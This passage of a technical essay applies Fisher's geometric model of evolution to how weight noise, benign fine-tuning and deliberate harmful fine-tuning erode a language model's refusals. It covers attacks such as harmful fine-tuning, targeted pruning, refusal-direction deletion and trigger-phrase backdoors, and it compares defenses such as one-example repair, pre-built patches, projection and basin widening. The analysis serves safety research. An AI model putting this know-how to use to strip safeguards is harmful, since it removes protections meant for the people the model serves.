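The mutation is therefore beneficial if cos φ is greater than r/2z. In a space of many dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one follows approximately a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. The probability that the mutation is beneficial is therefore

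1 − Φ(r√D / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give this result for large D.

A mutation one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum has about a 31 percent chance of being beneficial with 100 traits, 6 percent with 1,000 and 3 in 10 million with 10,000. Very small mutations have nearly an even chance for any number of traits, D, and Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by many tiny steps. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) recounts Motoo Kimura's later point that mutations with small benefits are easily lost by chance, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most. H. Allen Orr found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/D, which he called the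 cost of complexity.

D counts the traits under selection, whereas a model's weights correspond to sites in the genome. Hwang and colleagues expect sites to far outnumber traits in real organisms, so D should not be set equal to the number of weights. Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024), in *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, estimated a D of only about 9 from crosses between sunfish species. They compared how well hybrid eggs hatched when the mother came from one species and when she came from the other. With few traits, the two crosses tend to differ more. They recommend treating D as an effective number that summarizes how mutations affect fitness and need not match a list of actual traits.

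A flat direction in weight space, along which movement changes nothing, is like a trait that selection ignores, so it doesn't count toward D. Suppose a model's performance on a task depends equally on k directions, and the model is a distance z from the best point within them. Noise of size σ on every weight moves it about σ√k within those directions. Substituting r = σ√k and D = k into Fisher's formula gives a probability of improvement of

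1 − Φ(σk / 2z),

which doesn't contain n. With σ = 0.002, k = 100 and z = 0.1, the chance is 16 percent whether the model has 7 billion weights or 70 billion. Counting all 7 billion weights as traits would have made an improvement practically impossible.

The same formula helps explain the ES paradox, in which almost every noisy copy of a well-trained model scores worse than its parent. If training reduces z from 0.1 to 0.02 in this example, the chance that a noisy copy improves drops from 16 percent to 3 in 10 million, even though the noise and the number of weights stay the same.

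Fisher's formula gives the chance of improvement, so it can't directly give the chance that an accidental weight change ends refusals. A model that already refuses perfectly is at the optimum for refusal, and no change can improve it. A calculation by Simons and colleagues is closer to the safety question. They find that a random mutation of length a has an average squared effect of a²/D on one trait among D. This is the projected share for a one-dimensional subspace, with traits in place of weights.

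### How selection gives mutations a direction

In Fisher's model, mutations have no preferred direction, yet populations move toward the optimum. They do so because organisms that happen to be closer to it leave more offspring. Geneticists describe the result with the breeder's equation, which *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* gives as

change in average traits = Gβ.

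Here G is a matrix of the population's inherited variation in each trait and how the traits vary together, and β is the direction in which fitness rises most steeply. If the traits vary equally and independently, G only rescales β, and the population's average traits move straight along the fitness gradient. Evolution strategies work much the same way.

*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) reports that mutations favored by selection point toward the optimum when there are few traits, but become closer to perpendicular to that direction as the number of traits grows. It finds that with D traits, the squared length of a random mutation behaves like a sum of D squared normal random variables, and that of a selected mutation like a sum of D + 1. For small mutations, the extra term comes from movement toward the optimum. With 100 traits,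 about 2 percent of a selected mutation's squared length is in that direction, compared with 1 percent for a random mutation.

The direction becomes clear only after many selected mutations, because their sideways movements partly cancel, as in a random walk. With 100 traits, it takes on the order of 100 selected mutations for the movement toward the optimum to match the sideways movement.

### Where the analogy breaks

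A model's weights can change in much smaller steps than a site in a genome, which holds one of four letters and mutates by switching to one of the other three. Fisher's model avoids this problem by working with traits, "never descending into genotypic space," as *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* puts it. Fisher's landscape of traits has a single peak, but Hwang and colleagues show that the landscape of genomes can have many when organisms can only combine a fixed set of mutations. The average number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of mutations in the set. An organism can get stuck on a lower peak because every single mutation available to it overshoots the optimum or moves it sideways.

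Because genetic sequences are discrete, a target of L = 100 sites also has little in common with a safety subspace of k = 100 dimensions. The proof that isotropic noise has an average share of k/n relied on rotating the subspace onto the axes, and a string of letters can't be rotated this way. A genetic target is therefore always a set of sites, while a safety subspace can mix every weight in the model.

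Mutations also change very few sites, about 30 in 3 billion per generation at Lohmueller's rate, whereas rounding and ordinary fine-tuning can change nearly every weight. The noise column of the threshold table is therefore a better guide to rounding than the single-weight column, and neither column describes fine-tuning.

Sexual reproduction shuffles the DNA of two parents, which lets organisms keep useful mutations while discarding harmful ones. Simons and colleagues, like Bertram and Shafiei, simplify their calculations by assuming that each site is inherited independently. Without shuffling, a harmful mutation can spread by occurring in the same genome as a useful one. Plavskin and colleagues cite an experiment in which yeast that evolved without sex ended up less fit than yeast that evolved with it, which its researchers attributed to harmful mutations spreading in this way. A fine-tuned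 model is more like the asexual yeast, because it acquires the useful and harmful parts of an update together. Averaging the weights of several models is the closest equivalent to sexual reproduction, but it blends the models' weights instead of taking each weight from a single model.

Selection also preserves traits that have large mutational targets. Fast growth persists in yeast because slow-growing cells leave fewer descendants, even if 94 percent of mutations affect growth. When researchers weakened this selection, growth declined in most of the lines. A damaged model, by contrast, persists unless its developer tests it and then discards or repairs it. Mutation rates alone therefore can't explain why biological traits last, and their persistence is not evidence that refusals would survive a long series of untested changes.

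Mutation has no counterpart to the gradient. Selection can act only on variants that already exist, whereas backpropagation gives an optimizer a useful direction before the weights change. A person who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals is therefore more like a genetic engineer who already knows which sites to edit than a source of mutations.

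## Accidental and deliberate loss of alignment

The geometric argument's contrast between accidental and deliberate loss of alignment conflates two questions: whether the person changing the weights intends to weaken safety, and whether anything steers the change toward particular directions in weight space. The geometry is relevant only to the second question.

### Intent and direction

| | Undirected change | Directed change |
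|---|---|---|
| No intent to weaken safety | Rounding error | Benign fine-tuning |
| Intent to weaken safety | Random damage done on purpose | Optimized removal |

The argument in effect compares rounding error with optimized removal of safety behavior, and its conclusion is reasonable for those two cases. It doesn't extend to benign fine-tuning, which follows a gradient even though nobody wants to weaken refusals.

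Random noise added to a model's weights on purpose does no more harm than accidental noise of the same size. Springer and colleagues cite pruning experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which removing a selected 3 percent of the weights ended refusals but removing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect. An attacker could add more noise, but that might wreck the model. If the attacker instead tests many noisy copies and builds on the most compliant ones, the selection gives the changes a direction, which makes this a case of optimized removal.

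Fine-tuning a model on the same data with the same settings produces the same result whether or not the user intends to weaken its safety behavior. For example, a company might train on 100 lists and math problems because its product needs them, while an attacker trains on the same 100 examples because they are known to weaken refusals. A provider that screened the uploads for harmful content would approve both.

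Directions of weight change also differ in how much damage they do, as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers took the weight changes from three kinds of fine-tuning, scaled each to the size of a random perturbation, and tested the model at points along the way. The direction from the developer's own further training, on data similar to the original, behaved much like a random one. Along the direction from training on Alpaca, performance began to fall sooner and fell more steeply. Along the direction from ten training steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly, while math, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as they did under random noise. The researchers also searched for the most damaging direction, and a small move along it destroyed every ability they tested.

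A single update can mix directed and undirected change. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats a fine-tuning update as a signal plus independent noise and removes the part that resembles noise. The paper reports that this restored safety behavior in Llama models, although the method's cutoff was set without safety data. The same procedure also corrected a case in which fine-tuning had raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.8 to 15.6 percent.

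The discarded part can have singular values that resemble noise and still have a specific direction. If it were isotropic, the k/n calculation would make it unlikely to be the cause unless its norm was very large. The random control proposed earlier for benign fine-tuning would also settle whether direction matters here.

### Counting the steps

Suppose refusals fail once the weights have moved a distance δ inside the safety subspace, and each training step has length η. Steps that all point in one direction inside the subspace get there in δ/η steps. After T random steps, the expected squared distance inside the subspace is Tη²k/n, and setting this equal to δ² gives

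T = (δ/η)² · n/k.

With 100 safety directions among 7 billion weights and δ/η = 10, losing alignment takes 10 directed steps or about 7 billion random ones. If the safety subspace had 1 percent of the dimensions, it would still take 10 directed steps but only 10,000 random ones.

The table adds two cases. The middle column uses the earlier rough estimate for Llama 2, which puts n/k at most at about 2,550. The middle row describes an update that is mostly irrelevant to safety but has a slight, constant bias.

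| Direction of the steps | k = 100 | Llama 2 estimate | k/n = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All along one safety direction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 percent of each step's length along one safety direction | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| No preferred direction | 7 billion | 255,000 | 10,000 |

The number of random steps varies by a factor of 700,000 with the size of the subspace, while the number of biased steps hardly changes, because a constant bias soon outgrows the random movement. Even a good measurement of k would therefore help little in estimating the danger of benign fine-tuning, which depends far more on the size and consistency of the bias.

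Step counts also depend on the step length, η. Halving η doubles the number of directed steps and quadruples the number of random ones, so the ratio between them depends partly on the η chosen. Distance is a steadier measure because it doesn't change with η. The random walk ends about 8,400δ from its starting point if k = 100, and 10δ away if k/n is 1 percent.

A single random step of length 8,400δ would have the same effect as the 7 billion steps, but a change that long would probably wreck the model before it ended refusals. If k/n is 1 percent and δ is 1 percent of the length of the weights, as it was along Llama 2's harmful direction, the random change needs to be only a tenth as long as the weights. Plain 4-bit rounding, with an error of about 12 percent, would then end refusals. Whether this geometry predicts that rounding is safe therefore depends on how the subspace is defined.

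### Redundant safety mechanisms

The number of safety directions doesn't determine how hard it is to remove safety on purpose. Suppose a model has m safety mechanisms, each of which fails when the weights move a distance δ in its own direction, and the m directions are all at right angles to each other.

In one design the model needs every mechanism, so refusals end when any one fails. An attacker moves δ along a single direction, however many mechanisms there are. In the other design, any one working mechanism is enough. The attacker then has to move δ in all m directions at once, and by Pythagoras the length of that move is

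√(δ² + δ² + … + δ²) = δ√m.

Random noise in the weights disables any given mechanism with probability q. Isotropic Gaussian noise has independent components along perpendicular directions, so a model with m mechanisms loses its refusals with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m if it needs all of them to refuse, and q^m if one is enough. The table uses a q of 1 percent.

| Mechanisms | Directed distance, all needed | Random failure, all needed | Directed distance, one enough | Random failure, one enough |
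|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ | 1% | δ | 1% |
| 10 | δ | 9.6% | 3.2δ | 1 in 10^20 |
| 100 | δ | 63% | 10δ | 1 in 10^200 |

With 100 mechanisms, both designs have 100 directions that matter for safety. Noise that usually ends refusals in one design would almost never do so in the other, yet an attacker would need only 10 times as many steps, or 100 instead of 10 in the earlier example. Target size, in the genetic sense, and the difficulty of deliberate removal are therefore different quantities. Redundancy protects very well against undirected accidents but only modestly against an optimizer.

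Even that modest protection depends on the right angles. If every pair of directions has a cosine of ρ, the shortest move that disables all m mechanisms has length

δ √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, a single weight change partly disables all the mechanisms, so 100 of them raise the attacker's distance to 3.0δ instead of 10δ, and no number of mechanisms can raise it above 3.2δ.

Redundancy could also mislead anyone measuring the safety subspace. If any one mechanism is enough to maintain safe behavior, disabling another changes nothing, so a test that moved the weights in one safety direction at a time would find no sensitive directions.

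Real models probably combine the two designs. Springer and colleagues treat alignment as failing when any critical skill falls below an acceptable level, which matches the design in which every part must work. Guo and colleagues trace the damage that benign fine-tuning does to refusal mainly to the last layers. If refusal depends on a bottleneck there, duplicate mechanisms in earlier layers would add little protection. Guo and colleagues recommend alignment methods that spread safety more deeply through the network.

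### Repairing safety

A defender can also follow a gradient to repair the model. In the earlier two-response model, this safety gradient is close to zero while the model refuses reliably. As the model becomes more likely to comply, the safety gradient grows and the attacker's gradient shrinks, so the gradient for repair is largest when the damage is greatest.

Zhang and colleagues restored the refusals of a badly damaged Llama 3.1 8B using a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They chose it from 256 candidates by searching for the refusal that would best restore safety while preserving what the model had learned.

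The repair barely affected the skills that fine-tuning had added. After training on dialogue summaries, the same Llama model scored 71.3 on that task and gave harmful answers 30.9 percent of the time. The repair lowered the rate of harmful answers to zero and left the task score unchanged. It also worked when the harmful data included the repair question with a harmful answer, and when a hidden trigger phrase switched the harmful behavior on. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes over the example, as expected if the effect of a directed change doesn't depend on the number of weights.

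The repair has limits, some of them visible in the team's own results:

- Repair restores roughly the safety the model started with, so Mistral 7B, which complied with some harmful requests before any damage, still did afterward.
- GPT-4.1 took ten examples, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer.
- Adding more safety examples brought little further safety and noticeably reduced task performance.
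- When the team applied the repair directly as a weight change, a strength between about 1.0 and 1.2 times the standard setting worked best. Above that, the model began refusing harmless requests.

The repaired Llama's published answer to a request about pipe bombs also ends with almost the same sentence as the training example. The repair may have taught the model a stock reply, which would pass most refusal tests even if the repair did not restore everything the original safety training taught.

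A later test found much larger failures. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared safety regions, trained all the weights of two models on three harmful datasets and then tried the one-example repair. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a judge rated safe.

| Harmful training data | Llama 3.1 8B, damaged | Llama, repaired | Qwen 3.5 9B, damaged | Qwen, repaired |
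|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 18 | 100 | 3 | 36 |
| 500 examples | 10 | 67 | 5 | 53 |
| 1,000 examples | 11 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues had reported full recovery even after 1,000 harmful examples. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the three datasets in the newer test differ in content as well as size, and the two teams used different test prompts and judges. But one example evidently can't repair every kind of damage. Repair after benign fine-tuning may also take more examples when the fine-tuning was longer. Guo and colleagues needed ten refusals after 100 harmless examples and used 50 after 5,000. During the 50-refusal repair, a Llama model with extensive safety training lost 10.6 points on a reading test, though most other scores changed little.

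Li and colleagues propose preparing the repair in advance. They simulate a harmful customer by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data. After each simulated step, they train a low-rank patch to restore refusals without reducing performance on the ordinary tasks. The provider then adds the patch to every customer's model. Patched models gave safe responses 100 percent of the time in all six combinations from the table, and at least 94 percent of the time when customers mixed harmful data with a real task. Their task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores.

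Because the patch is a fixed list of weight changes, this result means a single direction in weight space can restore refusals in models damaged by quite different data. Attackers could also adapt to a fixed patch. The team left that problem for future work, along with how well patched models judge borderline requests.

Repair may not require training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the finding that deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights permanently disables refusal. It proposes doing the reverse by writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

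If a model's safety behavior is easy both to remove and to restore, the outcome depends on who changes the weights last. A provider that hosts customers' models can repair each one before deploying it. When a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can make the last change and skip the repair.

### Keeping updates out of the subspace

Given this geometry, developers could also try to prevent the damage by removing the part of each fine-tuning update that lies inside the safety subspace and keeping only the part at right angles to it. If the five premises held, this would preserve refusals and barely affect how well the model learns an unrelated task.

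The main objection to defenses based on projection is that useful and harmful training overlap, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, so it is hard to remove one without the other. Li and colleagues measured how much two published defenses of this kind reduced performance on useful tasks. On a mixture of math problems and harmful examples, SafeDelta kept 98 percent of the Llama model's responses safe, but math accuracy fell from 40 to 2 percent. SafeLoRA cut the score for dialogue summaries from 47 to 8.

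On purely harmful data, SafeDelta barely helped the Llama model, with 12 to 18 percent of responses safe compared with 10 to 18 percent without it. It worked better in the Qwen model after more harmful training, where the share of safe responses rose from 44 percent after 5 passes to 83 percent after 30. The team suspects that SafeDelta intervenes strongly only when an update has moved the weights far enough. If so, a small, well-aimed update could escape correction.

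Springer and colleagues object that projection accounts only for the geometry at the start of training, before curvature has changed the path. This objection is weaker against a defense that projects every step, because removing the part of each step that lies in the original subspace blocks all movement into it, including movement caused by curvature. Other directions may still become sensitive as the weights move. The team acknowledges that continually updated projections could follow these directions, but that would require estimating the Fisher matrix repeatedly during training.

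Yang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. Their method, AsFT, treats the direction from the base model to the aligned model as safe and penalizes weight changes at right angles to it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four tasks with 10 percent harmful data mixed in. On average, AsFT reduced harmful responses from 35.5 to 6.9 percent and raised task performance from 63.1 to 65.6.

These are good results, but they may have little to do with the alignment direction. If that direction is a single line in weight space, AsFT penalizes movement in all but one of billions of dimensions, which is almost the same as penalizing the update's total length. As a control, the team penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, and this didn't reduce harmful responses. The length of the update would explain that result too, since penalizing one dimension in billions barely limits it. Comparing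 AsFT with a plain length penalty would show whether the direction matters.

### Widening the basin

A developer could instead try to increase how far the weights can move before refusals fail. The existing basin shrinks less during fine-tuning if the training data is chosen carefully. Bach and colleagues measured the average safety margin along 100 random directions before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. Two models kept 62 and 72 percent of the original margin after training on the examples with the longest gradients, 73 and 78 percent after random examples, and 83 and 88 percent after examples with gradients near the median length. Examples with the shortest gradients preserved refusals better still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

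Guo and colleagues tried fine-tuning with ASAM, a method that favors flat regions, where nearby weights also have a low loss. After 100 harmless examples, attacks on the standard Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 33 percent of the time with ASAM and 64 percent without it. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 60 percent with ASAM and 58 percent without it. The team concludes that the protection weakens as training continues, although in a Llama model with extensive extra safety training, ASAM lowered attack success by about 18 percentage points at both dataset sizes.

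Chen and colleagues propose widening the basin much earlier, by adding Gaussian noise to the weights at every step of the original training, so that the model has to learn weights that work even when disturbed. In a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, this made performance much more robust to noise, and the model lost less in later fine-tuning. The model had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals would benefit.

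The team also proves that a wide basin limits the damage from any weight change, including an attacker's. Suppose a model keeps an average safety score of A, between 0 and 1, when noise of size σ is added to every weight. After fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − D/σ),

where Φ is the normal probability function from Fisher's formula and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The guarantee is for noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, so a provider relying on it would have to add noise before use, and someone who has the weights could skip that step.

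The guaranteed distance is also tiny. Qwen 2.5 7B is shown to score at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003, but the guarantee falls to 0.5 once fine-tuning has moved the weights by a total of 0.004, and to almost nothing at 0.015. The GRPO update described earlier moved the weights of a smaller model by 1.00.

The gap arises because the weight space has so many dimensions that noise of size 0.003 per weight moves the model only about 0.003 in any one direction. A model that keeps its score under this noise could therefore still have a sharp drop in score just beyond that distance, in a direction an optimizer could find. To guarantee a score of 0.8 after an update of length 1.00, the model would have to keep its score of 0.9 under noise of about 2.3 per weight, more than 100 times the size of a typical weight.
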